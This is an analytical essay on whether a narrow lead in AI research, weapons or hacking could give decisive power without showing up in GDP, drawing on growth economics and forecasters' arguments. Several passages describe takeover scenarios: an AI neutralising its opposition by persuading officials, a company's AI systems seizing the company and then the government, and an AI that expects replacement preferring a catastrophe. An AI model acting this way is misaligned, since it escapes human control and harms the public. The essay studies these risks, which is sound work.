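# Whether a narrow lead in AI could give decisive power without economy-wide growth

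## Decisive advantage, narrow leads and what GDP measures

Researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether a state, a company or an AI system acting on its own could use a lead in the technology to dominate the rest of the world while economic statistics barely changed. The lead could be in AI research, weapons or cyber operations (breaking into other people's computers to spy on them or disable them). The question has some practical importance because people sometimes use forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth as a stand-in for forecasts of its effect on geopolitics. If such dominance is possible, growth forecasts may be a poor guide to AI's geopolitical effects.

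### What makes an advantage decisive

The usual name for this kind of dominance, *decisive strategic advantage*, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined it as a level of technological and other advantages high enough for its holder to achieve "complete world domination". Bostrom had an AI in mind as the holder, but the definition applies equally to a government or a company.

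The definition concerns what the holder could do, whether or not it does it. A state that could disarm every rival at will but chose not to would still have a decisive strategic advantage for as long as it kept that ability. This makes the idea hard to test against history, because historians can only argue about how a war that the leading state chose not to fight would have gone.

Decisive advantage is also a very high standard, and most of what military historians call overwhelming superiority falls short of it. An army can crush its neighbour and remain exposed to every other power, and a government can frighten one rival into giving up a province but fail to intimidate the next.

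Whether a technology is enough for world domination also depends on circumstances, according to *Decisive strategic advantage*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. A technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, according to the entry, because the dominant party may need to be safe from attack both now and later. A group that released a plague and died of it along with most of humanity would have caused a catastrophe without holding a decisive strategic advantage.

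A *narrow capability lead* is a large superiority in one or a few fields, held by an actor whose wider economy is not growing unusually fast. If a country were far ahead in AI but its whole economy were also growing at 15 percent a year, its lead would not be narrow, and we could learn little from its case about whether a narrow lead is enough to give decisive power.

### Why a breakthrough in one field barely moves GDP

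Real gross domestic product (GDP), or measured output, is the value national statisticians record for what an economy produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. Statisticians can't simply add up quantities, since steel and haircuts have no common unit. In effect, they average the growth rates of individual goods, weighting each good by its share of total spending.

Coey (2025) illustrates an odd consequence of those weights with an economy that makes only houses and computer code. People want exactly one unit of code per house, and at the start half the workers build houses while the other half write code. Productivity in coding then grows without limit, while builders get no faster. Extra code is useless without extra houses, so workers move from coding to building. Output of both goods can approach but never exceed twice its starting level, because the entire workforce could build only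 twice as many houses as half of it did.

Arithmetic on Coey's example shows that most of the gains come early. When coders are ten times as productive as at the start, total output is about 82 percent higher. A further hundredfold improvement raises output only about 10 percent above that level. Code's share of spending falls from a half to 9 percent and then to 0.1 percent, so even very fast growth in code has little effect on the spending-weighted average.

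This is the *Baumol effect*, named after the economist William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s using the string quartet as his example of work that does not speed up. Sectors with slow productivity growth take a rising share of spending and hold back total growth. Coey's purpose is to warn against reading too much into this effect. An economy could have near-zero growth and still be transformed, with people far better off. He adds that the stagnation depends partly on how growth is measured. If statisticians valued all that code at fixed prices, growth need not fade to zero.

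The same logic applies inside production, where economists use the term *weak links* for tasks that hold back the whole because nothing else can fully replace them. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (*Journal of Economic Perspectives*, summer 2026), the Stanford growth economist Charles Jones observes that a desktop computer today gives its owner 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. The computer inverts a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones thinks it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will push growth above the roughly 2 percent a year that the United States has kept up for 150 years. But he expects the large gains to wait until automation has removed the vast majority of the weak links.

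Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a preliminary draft, put a number on the effect for software. Their calculation turns on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily producers can replace one input with another as relative costs change. At zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like the houses and the code. At one or above, making a single input infinitely productive is enough to send total output to infinity. At 0.5 the formula is short:

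Y = 1 / (s/x₁ + (1 − s)/x₂)

Here Y is output, x₁ is the effective amount of software, x₂ is the effective amount of everything else, and s is software's initial share of spending. Software accounts for about 2 percent of American GDP, so s is 0.02. If both inputs start at 1, output is 1/(0.02 + 0.98), which is 1. If software then becomes infinitely productive, the term 0.02/x₁ falls to zero and output rises to 1/0.98, or about 1.02, a one-time gain of about 2 percent.

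Other values of x₁ in the same formula give these results:

| Effective software, relative to the start | Change in total output | Software's share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| One hundredth | −66% | 67% |
| One tenth | −15% | 17% |
| Unchanged | 0 | 2% |
| Double | +1.0% | 1.0% |
| Ten times | +1.8% | 0.2% |
| Infinite | +2.0% | 0 |

The first doubling of a country's ability at software yields half of the GDP gain that any improvement in it could bring. A country could become a thousand times better than its rivals at software and add only about one ordinary year's growth to its GDP. Because that growth would be spread over the years the improvement took, it would not stand out in the statistics.

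The calculation assumes that nothing else changes, so that better software does not speed up research or help to automate any other task. That is a strong assumption for AI. The result also depends on the elasticity. Jones and Tonetti prefer 0.3, which brings the gain below 1 percent, while 0.75 would raise it to 6 percent. As evidence for a value below one, they cite the share of income that goes to computers in American private business. This share rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since dropped to 3.0 percent, although a chip now holds some 50 million times more transistors than in the 1970s. That is what one would expect if computing power were a poor substitute for everything else. But Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), who use 0.5 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, acknowledge that published estimates range from below one to above one. In *Why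 Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes most of the gap between economists' growth forecasts and those of AI companies to how seriously each side takes such bottlenecks.

The range of work AI can do affects GDP much more than how productive it is at any one kind. If AI became infinitely productive at cognitive work accounting for a third of GDP, instead of at software alone, the formula would give a gain of 50 percent at an elasticity of 0.5 and a little under 20 percent at 0.3. Korinek and colleagues, writing for the Anthropic Institute, which is attached to the AI company Anthropic, work through three scenarios in which GDP in 2030 is 1.6, 8.3 or 32 percent higher than it would be without AI, but they don't assign probabilities to them. In the most extreme scenario, which also uses an elasticity of 0.5, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by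 2030 and the economy grows by 15 percent a year. An economy with weak links can therefore still boom, but only if AI spreads across many kinds of work, and a narrow lead is by definition one in which AI has not yet done so.

Even if automation spreads, it is uncertain when growth would speed up. Jones and Tonetti simulate a future in which automation contributes to research, which leads to more automation. Growth rises to only 2.5 percent a year by 2075 if machines keep improving at the pace typical of American business, but incomes rise toward infinity around 2060 if the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry.

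### Power that the accounts leave out

So far the breakthrough has been civilian and has had a small but real effect on GDP. Some kinds of power, however, barely show up in GDP.

Governments do not sell defence to customers, so it has no market price. National accountants are usually described as valuing it at the cost of providing it, meaning pay, purchases and wear on equipment. Two missile programmes that cost $10 billion each would then count for the same amount, even if one produced a slightly better missile and the other let its owner sink any fleet in the world. This argument depends on how strictly accountants apply that rule. If they adjusted the price of weapons for quality, they would record part of the difference as growth, though it is hard to see what adjustment anyone would choose for a weapon with no predecessor.

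Civilian output raises a similar problem. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (2026) summarises an argument by the economists Diane Coyle and John Lourenze Poquiz that standard accounts may understate AI's contribution when it improves quality, saves time or produces outputs that markets price poorly. The examples given are text, code and designs, so extending the argument to weapons is an inference, though a natural one.

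Secrecy has a similar effect. Suppose a company trains an AI system that does research far better than any rival's, and uses it only in-house. Salaries and chips appear in the accounts as spending, but the system's value beyond its cost doesn't appear until the company sells something made with its help. A company or government that hoped to surprise its rivals would have good reason to delay such sales.

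GDP measures what an economy produces in a year. The ability to destroy things, or to make others obey by threatening to, is not production, and it can grow enormously without anyone producing more. Jones draws a similar conclusion from his own model. Weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because damage to one link can do great harm to the whole chain. His examples are a bad actor who uses an AI with superhuman skill at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. In a talk at Stanford in May 2026, Jones said that the large benefits arrive slowly but the harms can come quickly.

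The upper rows of the table show that infinitely good software would add 2 percent to output, while losing 90 percent of software would cut output by 15 percent and losing 99 percent would cut it by two thirds. The formula is crude for this purpose because it ignores people's ability to repair the damage or work around it, and nobody has shown that a cyberattack could remove 99 percent of a country's software for long. Even an attack that damaging would not by itself give the attacker dominance, because the attacker would still have to survive retaliation and then disarm or govern a hostile population.

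### The dispute

GDP can miss a shift in power, but that does not mean anyone could bring one about without the factories, power stations and tax revenue that GDP counts. There are three main positions on this. The first is that a narrow lead can be enough. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster on this side, has argued that GDP is the wrong measure to watch. The second is that lasting power needs a broad economy, meaning the people, industry, energy, taxes and supply chains that a leader may already have before AI adds to them. The third is that a lead becomes decisive only once it produces economic growth that keeps widening the leader's margin until the follower can no longer contest it. RAND, an American research organisation, calls this a *decisive economic advantage*.

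## The case that a narrow lead can be enough

Many forecasters define the arrival of powerful AI by its effect on the economy. Kokotajlo gives two examples in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020). Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster if people used it wherever it was profitable. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed calling the transition slow if world output doubled over a four-year period before it first doubled within a single year.

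Kokotajlo thought that both definitions tracked the wrong event. People who want to prevent an AI catastrophe need to know how long they have left to act. He called the time after which people have lost most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI the *point of no return*. It may come well before any visible takeover, perhaps when a company finishes training a dangerous system.

### Why a boom need not come first

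His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Progress in what AI can do would cause both faster economic growth and a point of no return.
2. The abilities that speed up growth may differ from those that bring about a point of no return.
3. The delay between gaining an ability and feeling its effects may also differ, and growth may have the longer delay.
4. A point of no return could therefore come before growth speeds up, possibly by years.

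For the first premise, Kokotajlo considers other things that could greatly speed up world economic growth, such as fusion power or space mining, and finds none likely to do so within twenty years. He then argues that anyone who expects the two events to happen together has to show that the abilities are closely linked and the delays similar. If all the important abilities did arrive at about the same time, AI could go from useless to capable of nearly everything so quickly that the growth figures would come out too late to help.

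A point of no return can come without anyone gaining a decisive strategic advantage. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, AI persuasion tools damage public debate so badly that people can no longer solve the safety problem. So only some of his scenarios bear on whether a narrow lead can give someone decisive power.

### How power could outrun the economy

Skill at politics or war may be easier to develop than the range of skills needed to speed up a whole economy. Kokotajlo offers little direct evidence for this beyond the fact that machines have mastered some supposedly hard skills before supposedly easy ones.

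Kokotajlo also argues that new AI abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. An AI has to be cheaper than workers to replace them, but it can advise a political faction without meeting that test. He imagines a single brilliant adviser that costs a million dollars a day to run, or $365 million a year. No employer would pay that for one worker, but many governments could afford it.

Economies also take time to change. Companies have to design new products and robots, test them and build factories, while competing with established firms that have already paid for theirs. Kokotajlo guesses that this could delay AI's effect on growth by several years. Wars and coups can be quicker. He cites Cortés's conquest of Mexico, which took two years.

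Growth could stay low even if the technology were ready, because governments in a cold war between superpowers might keep most of the world's best AI research off the market. If research tools also improved rapidly in secret, their developers might build several better generations, one of them dangerous, before the first useful tools pushed world growth above 3 percent a year.

Finally, an AI may only have to neutralise its opponents. In 2020 Kokotajlo described the opposition to a hostile AI as a tiny group of researchers and bloggers. The AI would only need to persuade officials to ignore them, as many respected people would already be advising. A company or government that dismissed the risk could use a weaker AI to win the argument in the same way. This could plausibly lead to a point of no return, but it would do little to bring about world domination, because winning an argument about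 safety doesn't weaken rival armies.

Kokotajlo combines several of these ideas in one scenario. A government partners with a leading technology company, takes over the country's major computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought, or about $20 million a year for the equivalent of one full-time employee. The AI is poor at handling objects but good at science and at predicting people, and it soon neutralises its opposition. It is too expensive to transform the economy, so world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. By Christiano's measure this is a slow transition, even though people lose control near its start.

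### Whether useful abilities would come first

Kokotajlo thinks AI could well make a point of no return possible before it speeds up the world economy, even though there are far more ways for AI to be useful than to be dangerous. A few useful applications would not be enough to speed up growth. AI would have to automate an unusually large share of human tasks, say 30 percent. By then, he thinks, it could well have automated enough of the tasks needed for at least one point of no return.

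Jones and Tonetti's formula for weak links supports the first half of this reply. If AI became infinitely productive at 5 percent of all work, output would rise by about 5 percent at an elasticity of 0.5. Over ten years, that would add half a percentage point to annual growth, which would be easy to miss. At 30 percent of all work, the gain would be 43 percent, or about 3.6 points a year, which would stand out.

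The second half is weaker, because a takeover has weak links too. A group that wants to seize a country has to plan the operation, break into computer systems, obtain weapons, recruit people and hold the ministries. If AI does most of this very well but nobody can do the rest, the attempt fails.

A good answer to this, which Kokotajlo doesn't give, is that people can do the missing steps. For example, an AI that advises a faction can rely on the faction's soldiers. Slow human work holds back growth because the economy needs it done every day and in ever larger amounts, but a coup may need it done only once.

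Kokotajlo's reply refutes the claim that useful applications must produce a boom first, but it doesn't show that danger is likely to come first. The 30 percent figure is illustrative, and he claims only that his conclusion "doesn't seem crazy". To make the stronger case, he would need to list the tasks that a takeover requires and estimate when AI will be able to do each one. Christiano has also objected that AI products may take much less time to develop than earlier products did, so companies could put each new ability to work before a substantially better one arrived. If so, the long delay in the third premise would shrink.

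Kokotajlo calls his arguments inconclusive and accepts that a point of no return could come at the same time as faster growth, or years after it. He is firm that GDP is only loosely connected to what matters. He also concedes that the stock-market value of leading AI projects would be a significantly better guide than GDP, so his argument doesn't imply that investors would miss a dangerous lead.

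### Aschenbrenner's lead of a few years

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, reached a stronger conclusion in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. In its second chapter, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, he accepts the economists' point that the tasks AI can't do will hold back the economy. But his argument requires AI to automate only one small occupation, AI research, and other work, such as cutting hair, could remain unautomated in the meantime.

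He thinks millions of automated researchers could plausibly speed up AI progress tenfold. He doesn't expect them to speed it up millions of times, because they would have to share limited computing power for their experiments. AI algorithms had been getting roughly three times more efficient each year, so ten years' progress in one year would make them about 100,000 times more efficient. He argues that this could turn human-level AI into *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than any person.

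Aschenbrenner turns to military power in a later chapter of *Situational Awareness*, *The Free World Must Prevail*. He expects superintelligent researchers to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the usual pace, a lead of two or three years is worth 20 or 30 years of ordinary progress. He estimates that the American-led coalition was about that far ahead of Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. He thinks even a lead of months could be decisive if AI improved fast enough, because the leader could have much more capable systems while its rival's were still roughly at human level.

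The Gulf War comparison is incomplete because the coalition had already built its weapons and trained people to use them, whereas faster research produces only designs. Aschenbrenner relies largely on industry to turn designs into military power. He expects robots to build factories that produce millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones, and he thinks economic growth could reach tens of percent a year. An actor with an economy like that would no longer have a narrow lead. American defence spending is roughly 3 percent of GDP, so a tenfold military buildup would by itself raise measured output by about a quarter, unless weapons became so cheap that spending hardly rose.

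He accepts that GDP might lag. Regulation and public resistance could slow growth in the civilian economy, while military competition could push governments to remove the same obstacles to weapons production.

The narrow part of his case concerns what a superintelligence could do before it had many factories. He suggests it might disable an enemy's forces by hacking them, threaten every opposing leader with a small swarm of drones, or design biological weapons. He is more tentative here, writing that early superintelligence "might be enough".

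### Alexander's nuclear comparison

Scott Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in 2025. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he describes a nearly pure case of a narrow lead, in which a data centre full of superintelligences exists in an otherwise unchanged world. AI systems take over AI research and reach superintelligence in about a year, mainly by improving software. That is too fast for factory construction or regulation to matter much. AI companies probably release few new models along the way, because they would rather spend their computing power on research.

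Alexander compares being the first to have superintelligence to being the first nuclear power. If the United States had nuclear weapons and was willing to use them, and Russia had none, the United States would win every conflict between them. He thinks superintelligence would be decisive in the same way, and that its owner might even be able to change a regime without bloodshed. The leader would therefore have a strong incentive to use its advantage before a rival caught up, and the rival would have an equally strong incentive to act first. If China expected to reach superintelligence three months after the United States, it might consider attacking American data centres.

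Much depends on the words "willing to use them". The United States had a nuclear monopoly after 1945 but, as Alexander acknowledges, did not launch the attack that his logic supports. American restraint doesn't refute the comparison, since an unused advantage can still be decisive, but it does suggest that a decisive advantage need not lead to domination.

Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, makes a much milder claim. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in July 2025, he argued that whoever first acquires AI with strong cyber abilities can repair their own software and plant backdoors in rivals' systems. He called this advantage "significant but perishable". Such an advantage could be decisive only if its holder used it to gain something more lasting before it ran out.

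### How their views have changed

Kokotajlo has become more confident since 2020, and now thinks that the point of no return will probably come before growth speeds up. But *AI 2027* also shortens the gap between the two. American industry converted to war production within a few years in the 1940s, and *AI 2027* supposes that superintelligences could manage a similar conversion in one. Alexander says he is sceptical of this. If it is right, GDP would not reflect the shift in power for perhaps a year or two, counting the year of software progress, which is less time than slow factories once seemed to imply.

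An economic boom can also come before superintelligence if governments delay the technology. Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41* (2026) describes *AI 2040*, a sequel to *AI 2027*, in which the preferred plan is a deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040. Real GDP grows by 50 percent in 2032 and then by an average of 100 percent a year through 2037, figures that the newsletter's author finds absurd. Because this is a plan rather than a forecast, it doesn't retract the 2020 argument, but it does make the order of events depend on policy as well as technology.

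Aschenbrenner now runs a hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness. In November 2026 he sent its investors a 167-page letter in which he predicts full superintelligence in 2028 (Dina, 2026, *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*). He still expects the narrow lead to come first. He describes a software phase that has already begun and a physical phase, with AI-designed chips and robot builders, that starts in 2028, according to an article from Tencent's technology desk (晓静, 2026, *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信*).

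The same article gives some support to his timetable. METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, used Anthropic's internal data to estimate that the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before on well-defined tasks by October 2026. It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance. In 2024 Aschenbrenner had forecast that AI would speed up the work by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026 or 2027. His later predictions are more speculative. He expects Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to automate 95 percent of the company's research and development by November 2027, but he concedes that he assumed the curve behind this forecast rather than fitting it to data, as 凤凰网's *巨亏65%后，“AI股神”发167页信押注2028超级智能与万亿AI收入* (2026) reported.

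Aschenbrenner also has a financial stake in being believed. His fund lost 65 percent of its value in the third quarter of 2026, and Anthropic is one of its largest bets, according to Hindustan Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's letter is wacky—and important*. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) found substantial support for his forecasts about AI and its infrastructure, but most of the political changes he predicted had not happened or had reversed. Neither the METR estimate nor his forecasting record tests his claim that faster AI research would produce military dominance.

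### Cost, speed, secrecy and willingness to act

Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner make opposite assumptions about cost. In some of Kokotajlo's scenarios, AI stays out of the economy because it is too expensive to replace workers. Aschenbrenner's 2024 calculations used a price of 3 cents per 1,000 tokens (the fragments of words that language models process) and equated an hour of human thought with 6,000 tokens, which works out at 18 cents an hour. If AI is that cheap, something other than price has to keep it out of the economy, such as poor robots, regulation, slow adoption or a decision to hoard the technology. Hoarding it would mean giving up an enormous income.

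The leader also has to move quickly. Suppose a state is six months ahead of its rival in research and both need a year to build what their AI designs. The leader will have the new weapons to itself for six months and must disarm every serious rival in that time. Before then, it has to get through a year of construction without anyone stealing the designs or attacking the factories. Software needs no such construction, which helps explain why hacking features so heavily in the narrowest versions of the case.

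The leader must also keep its work secret, and Aschenbrenner himself doubted that AI companies could. In 2024 he thought their security was so poor that China could easily steal their work, and that someone could pass on the key ideas behind an algorithm in an hour-long call. His case for a decisive lead therefore depends on much better security. Secrecy also makes coercion harder, because a government that wants others to give in has to show them what it can do. Once it reveals a method of hacking, they can start to repair the flaw it exploits.

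Finally, someone has to be willing to use the lead. A human leader would have to threaten or attack nuclear-armed states with weapons that nobody had used in war. An AI might be less cautious. Kokotajlo suggests that an AI that expected its developers to replace it might even prefer a catastrophe. Aschenbrenner hopes the United States would instead use a clear lead to offer China a deal. The United States would promise not to interfere with China and would share the peaceful benefits, in return for limits on the spread of superintelligence. China's leaders would accept only if they believed they had already lost.

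## The case that lasting power needs a broad economy

China's leaders could reject a deal like Aschenbrenner's if they expected to copy the American systems and then outproduce the United States. Most people who doubt that a narrow lead can be enough are thinking of something similar, but their reasons differ, and some count against a narrow lead much more than others.

### Wealth as the limit on military strength

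The historian Paul Kennedy gave the classic version of this argument in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987), which covers the rivalries of large states since 1500. He argued that states need wealth to pay for military power and military power to protect their wealth. The side with greater productive resources has tended to win long wars between coalitions. Kennedy didn't claim that wealth decides every war, and he thought military power often lagged well behind changes in economic strength.

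John Mearsheimer, a political scientist, made the idea more precise in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). He distinguishes a state's military power from its *latent power*, the population and wealth it can use to build armed forces. He measures wealth from 1816 to 1960 by iron and steel production and energy use, because a rich country without heavy industry could not make many weapons. Latent power limits the forces a state can build, but some states get closer to the limit than others.

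Both arguments concern the size of an economy, and neither requires it to be growing quickly. The United States or China could meet Kennedy's and Mearsheimer's conditions with the economy it already has, even if AI added nothing to its GDP. The resource argument is a much stronger objection to the idea that a small state, a company or an AI system acting alone could gain lasting power.

A made-up example shows how long better weapons might make up for a smaller economy. Suppose two states start with equal forces and spend the same share of GDP on weapons, but the rival's economy is three times as large as the leader's. AI designs let each dollar the leader spends buy as much strength as five of the rival's. In the first year, the leader adds five units of strength and the rival adds three. If the rival then copies the designs, it adds fifteen units a year to the leader's five and closes the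 two-unit gap in about ten weeks. The leader has a little over a year to win.

The leader could last longer if it could damage the rival's economy. In this example, it would have to keep two thirds of the rival's production shut down to avoid being overtaken. By the crude formula for weak links, a country would lose about that much production if it lost 99 percent of its software. The leader would also have to prevent repairs for as long as the contest lasted.

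Mearsheimer makes an exception for a contest in which production would come too late to matter. He thinks global hegemony is practically impossible unless one state gains clear nuclear superiority, meaning that it could destroy its rivals without suffering retaliation. He considers this unlikely, but if AI could bring about such superiority, his argument offers little reassurance. Mark Harrison's figures and Michael Beckley's statistical tests, discussed later, address the separate question of how often the richer side has won ordinary wars.

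### Ding on how technologies spread

Kennedy and Mearsheimer explain what wealth does for a state, while Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) explains how states get ahead economically during a technological revolution. Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues against the *leading-sector* theory, which holds that a country rises by being first to dominate a few new industries. A review published by the IMF (2024) counts Kennedy among the historians who popularised that theory, so he and Ding disagree about where economic power comes from. The leading-sector theory gives more support to the idea that a narrow lead is enough, because dominance in AI might then make a country the leading economy.

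Ding argues instead that the country that spreads a *general-purpose technology* through its whole economy fastest gains the most, wherever the inventors lived. Such technologies, like electricity, keep improving, have uses almost everywhere and work well in combination with other inventions. American firms pioneered fewer than a third of the important innovations in steel, electricity, chemicals and cars, the four industries usually credited with making the United States the leading economy. Ding credits the country's rise to the wide use of machine tools and interchangeable parts. He puts most weight on education and training that produce large numbers of ordinary engineers, because a few brilliant scientists can't install a technology in thousands of firms.

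Ding's test case is Japan, whose firms dominated leading sectors such as consumer electronics in the 1980s. By the older theory, Japan should have overtaken the United States, but it didn't. He argues that this was because computers spread faster and more widely through the American economy, which led to the productivity boom of the 1990s.

*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) is a roundtable in the journal *Asia Policy* in which several scholars respond to Ding's book and he replies. Of the contributors, David Kang objects most directly to the Japanese case. He thinks Japan was too small. He puts its population at about a third of America's, so its income per head would have had to be three times the American level for the two economies to match. He also blames Japan's failure to reform its economy, which grew by about 1 percent a year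 from 1990 to 2019.

Ding answers that Japan had about half of America's population and posed a real challenge. In the early 1990s its GDP per head peaked at around 85 percent of the American figure and its total GDP reached 71 percent. But those numbers can't both come from the same way of converting yen into dollars, because half the population at 85 percent of the income gives a total of about 43 percent. The 71 percent figure probably reflects the strong yen of the time. Kang's objection therefore survives in part. If Japan was too small to overtake the United States under either theory, its failure to do so is weak evidence for choosing between them, though Ding can still point to the difference in productivity.

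Daniel Drezner finds Ding's history persuasive but doubts its use for prediction, because people may recognise a general-purpose technology only in hindsight. He also points out that if such technologies take decades to raise productivity, a shift in power comes decades after its causes. That delay limits what the theory can show about a narrow lead, because Ding explains who leads economically after a generation of adoption, and a country could win or lose a war long before then. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen observe that even over the long run, the countries best at spreading technology have not always become dominant powers.

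Wei and Solingen also ask whether AI might differ from earlier technologies because it replaces workers and could drive its own spread. The mechanism Ding describes is slow largely because training people takes years. If AI systems could do the work of ordinary engineers, a country might install AI throughout its economy much faster than it installed electricity. Ding would then have less reason to expect a long delay, but the leader would still need widespread adoption to gain the economic advantage he describes.

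### Christiano's barometer

Paul Christiano, whose definition of a slow transition Kokotajlo criticised, expects growth to give some warning. In 2018 he called the growth of world output "a good barometer" for AI's other transformative effects, including large military advantages. He reasoned that very powerful AI should come before incredibly powerful AI. If incredibly powerful AI could raise economic growth to 100 percent a year, very powerful AI might raise it to 50 percent. He thought the gap between them would probably be years, rather than months or decades. Incredibly powerful AI would then arrive in a world that was already changing very fast, where rivals had strong AI of their own.

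Someone could agree with Christiano that AI will improve gradually and still expect GDP to be a poor indicator, for the reasons Kokotajlo gave. Gradual progress doesn't rule out a decisive lead either. If incredibly powerful AI comes two years after very powerful AI, a leader who is two years ahead will have the former while its rivals have only the latter. Christiano accepts a version of this argument. In a comment that Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) quotes, he agreed that a major power could "pull ahead of others technologically and eventually be able to win a war handily", and added that this would tend to take less and less time as progress accelerated. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano did not think the same was true of a company.

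The concession weakens the resource argument less than it may seem, because a major power already has a large economy. Kokotajlo replied that small groups often gain control of large ones. He was imagining a company that took over the American government through AI-aided lobbying and activism rather than war, perhaps after its own AI systems had taken over the company. If that worked, the company wouldn't need a broad economy of its own.

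But Kokotajlo wrote the review mainly to retract an argument for decisive leads, and the retraction helps Christiano's side. Suppose the leader has 30 secret ideas and its rival discovers 10 of them a year, so the leader is three years ahead. If AI then makes everyone's research ten times faster, the rival can find all 30 in less than four months. To remain three years ahead, the leader would need 300 secret ideas.

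Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead of two or three years could be worth 20 or 30 years of ordinary progress assumes that the leader does most of the important research itself and keeps it secret. If both sides kept all their discoveries to themselves, each would speed up in the same way. The leader would stay three years ahead, and those three years might come to contain decades of ordinary progress. But if 90 percent of the leader's new ideas came from public research, most of the acceleration would help the rival too, and the lead would shrink. Kokotajlo still guessed that a company with 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of the transition would probably have enough for a decisive advantage.

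### Erdil and Barnett on research and ordinary work

In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett explain why they doubt that AI will have its main effects in research. They wrote it for Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, where both then worked. They have since left and helped found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate ordinary jobs, so they now have a commercial interest in the forecast.

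Erdil and Barnett begin by arguing that formal research and development contributed little to past growth. American labour productivity grew by about 1.9 percent a year from 1988 to 2022, and official estimates attribute 0.2 percentage points of that to privately funded research. They double the figure to allow for public research, which brings it to about a fifth of the total. Investment in machines, buildings and other capital accounts for around half. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour for research. A company with AI that could do any job would therefore have a much larger market outside research than within it.

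Erdil and Barnett also expect AI to automate many ordinary jobs before it can fully replace researchers. They judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for only six of 14 tasks that medical scientists do. The rest involve work such as handling samples, operating equipment and planning long studies. They argue that by the time AI could do all of this, it would already have put so many people out of work that everyone would notice. A leader would then have little chance of surprising its rivals.

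The example works less well for AI research, the only occupation that AI must automate for Aschenbrenner's argument to hold. AI researchers mostly work on computers and don't handle tissue samples. Here Erdil and Barnett argue instead that researchers need computing power for experiments as well as good ideas. If neither can fully replace the other, a shortage of chips will eventually limit progress, however many automated researchers there are.

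The formula for weak links gives a rough idea of how much this matters. With a fixed amount of computing power, the largest possible speed-up from unlimited research labour is

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here s is the initial share of research costs that goes to labour, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, which must be below one. If labour accounts for half the cost and the elasticity is 0.7, a figure Erdil and Barnett cite for labour and capital in American manufacturing, AI could make research at most about five times faster, half the speed-up Aschenbrenner thinks plausible. With the same labour share, the limit is twofold at an elasticity of 0.5 and more than 500-fold at 0.9. Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of this elasticity for AI research, so the argument is a reason for doubt but doesn't settle the matter. METR's estimate that Anthropic's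 models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before is below all three limits, so it doesn't rule any of them out.

Even if Erdil and Barnett are right about where AI would produce the most income, their conclusion doesn't fully apply to power. Companies tend to pursue the highest income, but a government that wanted to disarm a rival might accept a much lower return. Erdil and Barnett agree that a technology that fully automated research and did nothing else would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. Their case against a narrow lead is strongest on timing, because it implies that rivals would see broad automation coming and have years to respond. It is weaker if AI research turns out to be easier to automate than most other work.

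### Narayanan and Kapoor on adoption and attack

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect that AI's power would remain limited even if AI research were fully automated. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity. They divide intelligence into capability and power, and expect people and organisations to keep most of the control, as Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reported on his blog. An AI system can become more capable without gaining the permissions, equipment or legal authority to use its new capabilities.

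Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, divide the path from invention to effect into four stages: developers build a model, they turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws change. The last stage can take decades. American air traffic control, for example, still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users were using them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge Ding's influence, but they apply the point to AI's risks as well as its economic benefits.

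They think self-improving AI would not remove these limits, because better technical design can't overcome obstacles outside the system. But they accept in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI becomes able to improve itself.

The low figure for ChatGPT also shows why slow adoption may matter less in war than in business. A technology changes an economy when millions of people use it, but a few hundred people in a military cyber unit could use an AI system to attack another country. Kapoor and Narayanan make this distinction in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 essay in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, where they write that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. They base their case for slow economic change on how long adoption takes, but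 their answer to misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI and how well society prepares.

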